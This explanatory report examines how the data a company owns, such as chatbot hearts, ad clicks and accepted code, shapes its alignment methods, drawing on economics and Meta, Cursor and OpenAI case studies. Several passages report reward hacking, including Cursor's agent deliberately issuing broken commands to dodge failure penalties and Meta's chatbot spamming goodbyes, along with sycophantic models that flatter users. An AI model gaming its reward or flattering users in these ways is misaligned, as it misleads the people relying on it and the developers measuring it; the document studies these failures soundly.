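# How the data a company owns affects the alignment methods it develops

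## What are alignment methods made from, and what data do companies hold?

In artificial intelligence, alignment means making a model behave as intended. Companies do this mostly by training their models on data, which can be examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, or some other measure of success. Some of this data is proprietary, meaning one company holds it and rivals cannot freely obtain it. Meta can count the clicks on an advertisement and the hearts on its chatbot's replies. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can see which suggestions programmers keep. OpenAI has the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Does such data influence which alignment methods a company develops? Does it also influence what the company takes "alignment" to mean, given that "as intended" could refer to the intentions of the user, the advertiser or the company itself?

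In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He argues that the substance of alignment depends less on the details of the optimisation algorithm than on which objectives a company picks and what data it uses to represent them. He also notes that companies can treat this data as intellectual property that gives them a competitive advantage. His argument is about data in general and does not show that a search company and a social network end up with different methods. No published study appears to test that directly.

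### How post-training works

A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of general text to predict the next word. After this, it can continue a document fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. The training that follows, called post-training, shapes the model's behaviour. An alignment method is any procedure for training or testing a model so that it behaves as intended, and most alignment methods are part of post-training.

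Alignment training usually starts with a set of example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update, describes how OpenAI trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models. When a stronger model writes the examples, engineers call this distillation.

The next type is preference data, which records which of two answers someone judged better. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this data is attractive because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A worker reads a prompt and two answers and marks a choice, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the trainers may later reduce to a plain A or B. Even if both answers are wrong, the model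 can still learn from the less wrong one.

Training involves far too many answers for people to judge each one. Engineers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good an answer is. The standard link between its scores and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Under the usual loss function, a pair adds about four times as much to the loss when the rejected answer scores 1 higher as when the chosen answer does.

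The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes from this that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measure of quality. The data does not determine the score for kinds of answers that people did not compare.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this would push the model towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

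maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. An answer that training has made ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten), and β sets the weight of that contribution. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used this objective at Meta but also subtracted a length term, because their model tended to write ads that were too long.

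Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses a reward model based on human judgements. Companies now combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its written specification and whether users like the answer. It states that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

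### Reward hacking, on-policy data and A/B tests

A reward is a proxy for what the trainers want, and training exploits any gap between the two. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

How a model hacks its reward depends on the data behind that reward, so a company's data also affects which fixes it has to develop. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained partly on the predicted chance that a user would put a heart on its reply. When this reward was optimized too strongly, the chatbot kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a different hack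 by Cursor's coding agent, which was trained on code edits. Cursor discarded any training example in which the agent issued an invalid command to its tools. The agent learned to avoid the penalty for failing a task by issuing a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete feature needs this data because the mathematics of their update assumes the recorded suggestions came from the current model. After one update, the recorded data is out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to programmers and collect more. This cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Lambert uses the term more loosely for preference data, to include answers from a closely related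 model.

A reward model loosens the requirement further, because one trained on old human choices can still score a new model's answers. The reward model for Meta's ad writer, for example, learned from past campaigns in which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture. So an archive is enough for some methods, while others need a live product with many users and the engineering to update it several times a day.

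An A/B test randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two ad-writing models and, after ten weeks, compared their click-through rates (the share of views that lead to a click). Because assignment was random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. But an A/B test measures only what the product logs. OpenAI's A/B tests of its April 2025 ChatGPT update looked good because users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after launch because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses.

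### Where a reward can come from

*From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, experts, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels, and says the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If the labels are clicks, the reward model cannot learn to distinguish an honest ad from a misleading one that gets as many clicks.

Companies with popular products can also use recorded signals, which are logged user actions that engineers can turn into a training target. Some are easy to convert. Cursor trains its autocomplete with a reward taken almost directly from whether users accept or reject a suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company tracks how often programmers accept Copilot's suggestions and how many of the accepted characters they keep.

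Search behaviour is harder to use. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers searches on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. The training questions come from the platform's logs. The reward comes from fixed rules and from AI judges calibrated by human experts, and it includes checks on grounding (whether an answer rests on retrieved documents). The A/B test measures users' behaviour, such as searching again after reading an answer. A company can therefore own a log without using it as a reward, which matters for any claim that the data dictates the method.

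Ratings in chat products are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users ever click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that asking for ratings too often lowers satisfaction.

| Source of reward | Who holds it | Cost of collecting it | What it can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Whoever pays for the work | $1 to over $10 per comparison, by Lambert's estimate | A considered choice between two answers, under written guidelines | What everyday users want, where that departs from the guidelines |
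| Reactions | Operators of chatbots in social apps, such as Meta | No fee per label; Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of messages | That a reply pleased someone | Why it pleased; whether a refusal was right |
| Ad clicks | Advertising platforms, such as Meta | No fee per label; a by-product of showing ads | Which of two texts drew more clicks from thousands of people | Whether the ad was honest; purchases, except through a rough link |
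| Search behaviour | Search engines and content platforms, such as RedNote | No fee per label; turning it into a reward takes expert work | What people ask, and whether they search again | Whether the answer was true |
| Accepted code | Makers of coding tools, such as Cursor and GitHub | No fee per label; needs fast collection and deployment | Whether a programmer accepted a suggestion and kept it | Faults the programmer did not notice |
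| Chat ratings | Chatbot operators, such as OpenAI | No fee per label; few users give them | Approval or disapproval of a whole answer | The reason; whether the user was merely flattered |
| AI feedback | Anyone with access to a capable model | Under $0.01 per judgement, by Lambert's estimate | Fit with written principles | Faults the judging model cannot detect |
| Automatic checks | Anyone with tasks that have checkable answers | Writing the checks, then computing time | A correct sum or a passed software test | Tone, taste, or whether the task was the right one |

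The costs of recorded signals in the table are partly inference, because nobody bills a company for each click. The main expense is the product that attracts the users, which the company has usually paid for already for other reasons. For paid comparisons, Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000, typically delivered over about six weeks. At his prices, that buys from under 50,000 to about 500,000 comparisons. Cursor's autocomplete handles more than 400 million requests a day, a scale no annotation budget reaches. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because an annotator weighs two answers with care while a programmer just presses a key or doesn't, and not every request produces a visible suggestion. Lambert also reports that people in the industry often see human data as a moat, meaning a lasting competitive advantage that comes from data rivals cannot get.

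AI feedback and automatic checks give reason to doubt that belief, because a company can obtain both without users. In AI feedback, a model judges the answers in place of people, usually by following written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A reward that comes from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. If these substitutes captured all the information in users' behaviour, ownership of the logs would hardly matter.

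Researchers disagree about how much the logs add. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) concludes that the complaints and corrections people type to chatbots reveal a lot about users but are a noisy signal for training. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the AI judges researchers use to measure the benefit understate it. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large and a small model revise the original answers with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. In the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

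Those two percentages are less reliable than they look, because an AI model also decided whether each problem had been fixed. On real conversations, its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same researchers ran a cleaner test in which they planted errors in good answers, so they knew what a fix had to contain. Agreement there was 0.81, and the judge chose the working revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. These cases were hard by design, because the model had failed to find the fault unaided. Still, even in the best of the four results, the judge passed over the real fix about one time in five, and a company that trained only on the judge's verdicts would lose those corrections.

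## Why would the data a company owns affect the method it chooses?

Whether those lost corrections are worth collecting depends partly on economics, including what they cost to collect and whether they would give the company a lasting lead over its rivals.

### Learning from customers

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study what they call data-enabled learning. A firm uses customer data to improve its product, the better product attracts more customers, and those customers produce more data. The model in Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020) has two firms, an incumbent and an entrant, which compete on price in every period. Customers value firm i's product at

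sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the value of the product without any customer data, and Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the firm has already won customers. The learning curve fᵢ gives the value that this experience has added. It never falls, and in the basic model it goes flat once the firm has nothing left to learn. The entrant wins the market if its basic product is better by at least Δ, that is, if s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where

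Δ = (1 − δ) · Σ δʲ · [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. So Δ is a weighted average of the incumbent's current and future leads in learning, with each firm's learning calculated as if that firm won every period.

As an invented example, suppose the incumbent has finished learning and its data adds 10 to the value of its product. The entrant has no data, but each period of sales would add 4, up to a maximum of 20. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's weighted average is about 14.7 and Δ is −4.7, so the entrant wins even with a somewhat worse basic product. It can afford to sell cheaply now to get the customers it will learn from. If δ is 0.5, the entrant's average is 3.9 and Δ is 6.1, so the incumbent wins unless the entrant's basic product is much better.

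An archive of old data therefore doesn't guarantee a company an advantage. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026), which uses Google's search monopoly as its case study, similarly argues that market power comes more from control over future data than from the datasets a company has accumulated.

A product can learn across users or within one user. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's trips improve the traffic predictions for everyone. A Nest thermostat mostly learns one household's habits. In the model, the condition for winning is the same in both cases, but the winner earns more when it learns across users. With within-user learning, a forward-looking customer knows that buying from the leading firm today will make the rival's product a worse fit for her later, which weakens her bargaining position, so the leading firm has to offer her a lower price to compensate. A single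 driver doesn't need this discount, because her trips barely affect either firm's predictions.

Training a reward model on all users' reactions is an example of learning across users. Chatbot memory is an example of learning within a single user, and *The Memory Wars* (2025) describes it as a source of lock-in. Memory can make it harder for existing users to leave, but what a chatbot remembers about one person doesn't help it serve a new user.

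### Why data advantages are often overrated

*Is knowledge power?*, an article for general readers by the economists Hagiu and Wright, gives seven reasons why data may bring less of an advantage than people expect. Several depend on the shape of the learning curve. A thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, so new competitors can soon catch up, and the thermostat maker Nest now faces several. Self-driving cars, by contrast, must handle rare events such as dust storms, so going from 90% to 99.99% accuracy takes far more driving than reaching 90%. That improvement is also worth far more, because it makes the system safe enough to use widely.

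It isn't clear which of these curves alignment follows, but it plausibly follows both. A modest number of ratings may teach a chatbot which tone people like, while rare and serious failures may only show up after millions of conversations. If so, a large private log would be most valuable for finding those failures.

Data can also go out of date. Cursor's autocomplete is an extreme case because its training needs on-policy data, which has to come from the current model, so the company's advantage lies in its current users.

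A company's data may also give it little advantage if customers care more about other things, as television buyers care more about the picture than about recommendations. Rivals may be able to copy an improvement they can see, or buy similar data elsewhere. A large dataset may also not fit the task. The company x.ai built an agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google had no relevant data at all, despite its calendars and emails, because its records did not show how people respond when an AI agent negotiates with them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the same problem arises in alignment, where a log of what people did before a model existed does not show how they would react to the model's answers.

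### Competition affects who gets the data

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm learns automatically whenever it sells. In practice, a firm has to choose how to learn, and trying out uncertain options can annoy current users. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) study this choice in *Competing Bandits*. Two firms face the same multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly picks from several options and sees only the result of the one it picked. Users arrive one at a time and choose a firm, and each firm learns only from its own users. A firm can commit to a greedy algorithm, which always picks whatever looks best so far, or to a better one that explores by sometimes trying a less promising option to learn more about it.

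When every user goes to the firm with the higher expected quality, the theory predicts that both firms will choose the greedy algorithm, even though it often performs poorly in the long run. The simulations illustrate why. A firm that explores gives some early users worse results, so it loses customers, collects less data and falls further behind. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral". If some users choose at random, a firm with a sufficiently better algorithm can survive the early losses and win.

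Their simulations also include a firm that enters first and is the only option for users for a while. This firm has an incentive to choose a more advanced algorithm, while the late entrant often does better with a greedy algorithm. So access to users can change which learning method serves a firm best, even when both firms face the same problem. A small head start in data can also grow into a large difference in market share.

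This model is simplified, though. Its firms do not compete on price, cannot buy data elsewhere and do not change their algorithms in response to each other. But a company that trains language models can pay annotators to compare strange answers that no customer will see, so it can explore without driving users away.

### How much does feedback matter for language models?

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a study of the market for large, general-purpose AI models, Vipra and Korinek noted that conversations with a chatbot can become training data that improves it. But they considered such effects relatively minor next to economies of scale, which arise because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. In a rewritten version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they said this feedback mattered but still wrote that user data "is not the main source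 of quality gains".

By November 2024, sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. These results are evidence that companies could catch up. Because the ranking comes from human votes, it also suggests that newcomers can learn to write answers people like without years of chatbot logs. However, xAI had a close relationship with the social network X and trained on its data. The results also don't measure how much of a model's quality comes from user data, and a general leaderboard is weak evidence of how well models do specialised tasks such as writing ads or completing code.

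The economists Korinek and Vipra expect private data to be most useful for specialised tasks. A manufacturer, for example, could adapt a model using its own production records. Korinek and Vipra also describe substitutes for private data, such as synthetic data, which a company can generate with computing power instead of collecting examples.

A simple equation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests why a company with many users might nevertheless invest in methods for using their data:

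rate of change of D = η · Q − μ · D

D is the firm's stock of useful data, Q is how much people use its product, μ is the rate at which data goes out of date, and η is how efficiently the firm turns raw logs into a good training signal. If usage is steady, the stock settles at ηQ/μ. Raising η by 10% adds 10% to the stock, which is a lot of data for a firm with a hundred million users and very little for one with ten thousand. An alignment method that extracts a usable reward from hearts or keystrokes raises η, so the companies with the largest logs have the most to gain from inventing one.

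Some developers make this commercial argument openly. *Echo* (2026) describes a method for training on records of product use and calls such data a "Strategic Moat". It predicts that the leading agent will be the one that most efficiently turns its real-world use into a better model. The forecast comes from people who build such a system, and they may be overestimating its importance.

### Evidence from facial recognition in China

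The most direct evidence that access to data changes what firms produce comes from a different part of AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. When a police department hires such a company, the company can gain access to non-public video from street cameras. The economists asked whether companies with access to more of this data went on to develop more software for commercial customers, such as shops.

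They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them with a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They measured output using the official register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. They could not see how much data each contract provided, so they counted how many high-resolution cameras per resident the authorities in each prefecture had bought. They classed a contract as data-rich if the prefecture was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. Among firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 had a data-rich contract and 532 a data-scarce one.

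The study uses a triple-differences design. It compares output before and after a firm's first contract, between firms at different stages, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. In simplified form, the model is:

software released = firm effect + period effect + effect of a police contract + extra effect if the contract was data-rich

The firm effect controls for lasting differences between companies, and the period effect controls for changes that affected the whole industry. Comparing the two kinds of contract removes the effect of benefits that any police contract brings, such as money and political connections, leaving the term of interest.

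Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products. Firms with data-rich contracts had released a further 1.9 (standard error 0.55, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20.2% relative to their level before the contract. This extra output fluctuated in the earlier periods, from about 1.0 after one year to 0.5 after eighteen months and 0.8 after two years. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 extra products for government customers, a rise of 51.9%, so the commercial gain did not displace government work.

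Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had already produced more software, with an average of 27.4 products against 21.2, so the result could simply reflect better firms winning those contracts. But Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the contracts began. The result also held after they controlled for the firms' age, funding and earlier output, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai or contracts in a firm's home province. It even held for subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, where a new contract should do less for the firm's reputation.

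After receiving data-rich contracts, firms also wrote more software for storing, transmitting and managing data. When the economists controlled for how well placed each firm was to benefit from such tools, the main estimate barely changed. They conclude that much of the effect comes directly from the data and the algorithms trained on it.

The measurements are rough. Cameras per resident are only a proxy for the data a firm received, and places with many cameras may differ in ways the controls do not account for. The model that sorted products by type of customer had a median accuracy of 72%. A bigger limitation here is that the study compares different amounts of the same kind of data, and counts products without examining training methods. It does not concern alignment, but it does support the more basic premise that firms with access to more data build things they would not otherwise have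 built.

### Four channels from data to method

If data affects what a company builds, it could affect the choice of alignment method in four ways. These are inferences from the economics studies above, none of which tests them on alignment.

The simplest reason is that owned data costs less, because a company can reuse signals it already records and several teams can use the same ones. Turning a log into a reward can still take expert work, as it did at RedNote. Owned data saves the most money when the recorded action is already close to what the company wants, such as a programmer accepting a suggestion.

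A company may also choose a method that needs its private data because rivals would find it harder to copy. In Hagiu and Wright's model, adding the same amount to both firms' learning curves does not change the incumbent's advantage. Likewise, a company may have to adopt a published technique that works equally well for everyone just to keep up, but the technique won't put it ahead. A technique that needs private data can keep its value even after the company publishes the algorithm, because rivals still lack the data. This protection is incomplete, since a rival may be able to reproduce some of the resulting behaviour through distillation.

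A company's existing staff, metrics and testing systems also affect the method it chooses. An advertising business employs people who know how to run A/B tests on clicks, and its managers already trust click-through rates. A method that improves those rates is easier to build and justify than one that needs a new measure of success. The data-management software in the Chinese study is a related example of firms building tools around their data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) similarly notes that feedback from a deployed model can help a company refine its evaluation routines and its adaptation of the same model family. Existing staff, metrics and tools could lead a company to keep using a method even after the original data is no longer especially useful.

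Laws and privacy promises can stop a company from using data it holds. Vipra and Korinek cite a 2023 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission barred Amazon from training Alexa's algorithms on improperly obtained children's data. Such restrictions push a company towards the methods available to firms without the data. Mandatory data sharing would give other firms access to the data.

### An example with invented numbers

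Two hypothetical companies, Bazaar and Quill, each want a model to write useful summaries of product reviews. Bazaar runs a shopping app where millions of people read the summaries and can click "helpful". Quill sells writing software to shops and has no contact with their shoppers. The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Method | Value of the improvement | Cost to Bazaar | Cost to Quill | Net gain for Bazaar | Net gain for Quill |
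|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from shoppers' clicks | 2.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 1.4 | −3.6 |
| Paid comparisons | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI feedback | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

To get clicks, Quill would also have to spend 5.0 on building an app and attracting shoppers. Bazaar therefore trains on clicks and Quill pays annotators, although the two companies have the same task and put the same value on each improvement.

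The other channels change these numbers. If Bazaar's advertising team already has a system for processing clicks, the cost of using them might fall from 0.6 to 0.2, which would make clicks even more attractive. If rivals could quickly copy what a model learns from annotators and AI judges, those two methods would be worth less. And if Bazaar had promised never to train on shoppers' behaviour, it would choose paid comparisons, as Quill does.

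The difference between the companies also depends on how good the substitutes are. If AI feedback improved until it was worth more than 1.2, Quill would switch to it. Above 1.6, Bazaar would switch too, and both companies would use the same method despite their different data. This is why the disagreement over how much information AI judges miss matters. The table counts only what the company values. If shoppers click "helpful" on flattering but misleading summaries, the table omits the harm to them unless it eventually costs Bazaar money.

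### Four predictions

If ownership of data really affects alignment methods, four things should be true:

1. **Methods follow the owned signal.** Advertising platforms should develop methods that learn from clicks, and makers of code editors should develop methods that learn from accepted code. This is a weak test, because a code editor needs a model that writes good code whatever data its maker owns.
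2. **One firm with two kinds of data builds two methods.** Comparing teams inside one company holds its leadership and overall resources roughly constant. The teams' tasks will usually still differ, however.
3. **Methods change when access changes.** A company that gains a popular product, or loses permission to use its logs, should change how it trains its models. This is the most informative test, because the company and often the task stay the same. Since companies change their methods frequently anyway, the timing and direction of the change both matter.
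4. **Firms without data find substitutes.** They should rely more on paid annotators, AI feedback, automatic checks or distillation, or try to get users of their own. If companies with large logs rely on the same substitutes to the same extent, owning data probably makes little difference to the choice of method.

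## What do companies build from social reactions and advertising clicks?

Meta is a good test of the second prediction, that one firm with two kinds of data will build two methods. It has both reactions to its chatbot's replies and clicks on the ads it shows, and in 2025 its researchers published a training method for each. Han and colleagues trained the Meta AI chatbot partly on heart reactions, while Jiang and colleagues used ad clicks to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new ad wording to advertisers.

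### Turning hearts into a reward

Meta AI users can give a reply a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to collect, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each user had sent. Users whose share of loved replies was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down.

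These effects are small. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a 51.9% chance, and 10 points is a very large increase for a reaction that users give to about one message in a thousand. The regression also can't show whether pleasing replies kept people around or enthusiastic people are more likely both to give hearts and to return.

The reward model is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the probability that the last reply will get a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many hearts takes

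100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million messages.

A chatbot that sends a million messages a month would need more than eight years to collect this many hearts, if its users gave them at the same rate. A smaller company could train on fewer hearts, but this dataset was only practical for a company with a very large audience.

The form of the data also created a technical problem. A heart applies to one reply in one conversation, without the second answer that an annotator would compare it to. The model therefore has to distinguish hearts given because the user liked the reply from hearts given because the user was in a good mood. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters using a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic. They kept one random answer from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a classifier on these single answers. The classifier ranked answers only about 3% less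 accurately than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. A company that relies on annotators has little reason to run this experiment, because its data already comes in pairs.

On 5,000 later conversations, the heart predictor had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would rank a random reply that got a heart above a random one that didn't 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated with the measured change in the rate of hearts at 0.95. Han and colleagues therefore recommend it as a check before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, and a predictor can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise its score.

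The predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

### What the hearts cost

Han and colleagues combined the heart predictor with a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, both trained on paid annotators' preferences. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the three chatbots, each of which received at least a million prompts.

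| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

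The smaller gain is less certain than it looks. The significance test assumes that prompts are independent, but Meta randomised users rather than prompts, and someone who likes giving hearts may give several. Ten prompts from one person contain less information than one prompt each from ten people. The reported p-value for the moderate version is 0.034, and the result would lose significance at the usual 0.05 level if the true variance were about 17% higher than assumed. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of 0.02 between the same user's reactions would raise the variance that much. The 28% gain is much safer, since it would lose significance only if the variance were about nine times as high as assumed.

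Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages don't mean much, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. The aggressive version scores 0.25 below the baseline, so the helpfulness model predicts that the baseline's answer would be preferred about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% against the moderate version. In training, optimizing for hearts was mostly compatible with helpfulness but conflicted with safety.

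The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the rate at which users left hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart because people often leave one as they finish a chat. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the chatbot kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

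This failure is awkward because Meta chose hearts partly for their link to people coming back. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would count only where it made sense. In the published experiments, they limited the problem by giving hearts a lower weight.

### Meta's other chatbots and a mental health app

Another Meta project gave reactions an even smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company trained the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. They found this user data noisy even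 after extensive filtering. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team used only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help select example replies for the model to imitate.

Meta's private data still shaped the method, because real conversations supplied the prompts. In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more engagement per active user than learning on prompts from older models' conversations. Meta had millions of interactions to learn from, but it paid annotators for preferences and took the conversations they judged from its logs. It also tested every new model on users to determine whether it was an improvement, and seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement. These models went live between July 2024 and April 2025,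 before Han and colleagues published their method, so they don't show that Meta tried hearts and then abandoned them.

The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. After this failed release, Nie and colleagues began treating a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward.

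Any single reaction is a weak signal, so a company can instead predict many behaviours at once. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, trained a model to make 39 predictions about what a user will do next, such as agree, complain, report an insight or return within some number of days (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*). The reward is a weighted sum of these predictions, so the company can penalise behaviours it considers harmful by changing their weights, without retraining the predictor.

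Most of their comparisons used simulated users. Rewarding only the predicted chance that a user would return raised predicted retention less than half as much as the full mixture did, because a single reply barely changes whether someone comes back days later. Rewarding only agreement from the user achieved 95% of the mixture's gain, but the researchers identify this as sycophancy. Users also wrote shorter messages to chatbots trained to please. They showed signs of distress less often, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to people disclosing less rather than feeling better. The company could hardly have told the sycophantic chatbot from the better one by looking at retention alone.

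The final version increased retention in a live A/B test. That doesn't show that users' mental health improved, and Slingshot has a commercial interest in retention. The researchers argue that people must keep coming back in order to benefit, and they cite earlier work on Ash in which people who used it more had larger improvements in depression scores. They could not measure symptoms at this scale because too few users complete the surveys.

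### Turning clicks into a reward

Ad clicks are much easier to compare than social reactions. Jiang and colleagues turned Meta's records of past campaigns into about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, and marked the ad with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each on Facebook.

They tried a pointwise reward model, which learns to predict a text's click-through rate, and a pairwise one, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn which of two texts did better. The pointwise model was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because clicks depend heavily on the product, the picture and the audience. A dull restaurant ad may get more clicks than an excellent ad for office furniture. Comparing two texts from the same campaign removes those differences.

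The pairs were still noisy. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. The weaker text will get more clicks by chance about 29% of the time. Meta's system also favours the text that is performing best when it delivers ads, so the two texts may not have reached quite the same people. The finished reward model chose the better text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

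Training against such a weak reward model can easily go wrong. The reward kept rising, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Penalties for excessive length and for drifting from the starting model did not fully prevent this. Jiang and colleagues decided when to stop by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human preference labelling. So even a project built around a measurable business result needed people to judge the quality of the writing.

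In the ten-week test, advertisers with access to AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with the older model (roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to twice the estimate. Jiang and colleagues randomised advertisers and analysed the results by advertiser, which avoids the problem with the heart experiment. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the rate was 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the older model, or 13% higher with AdLlama.

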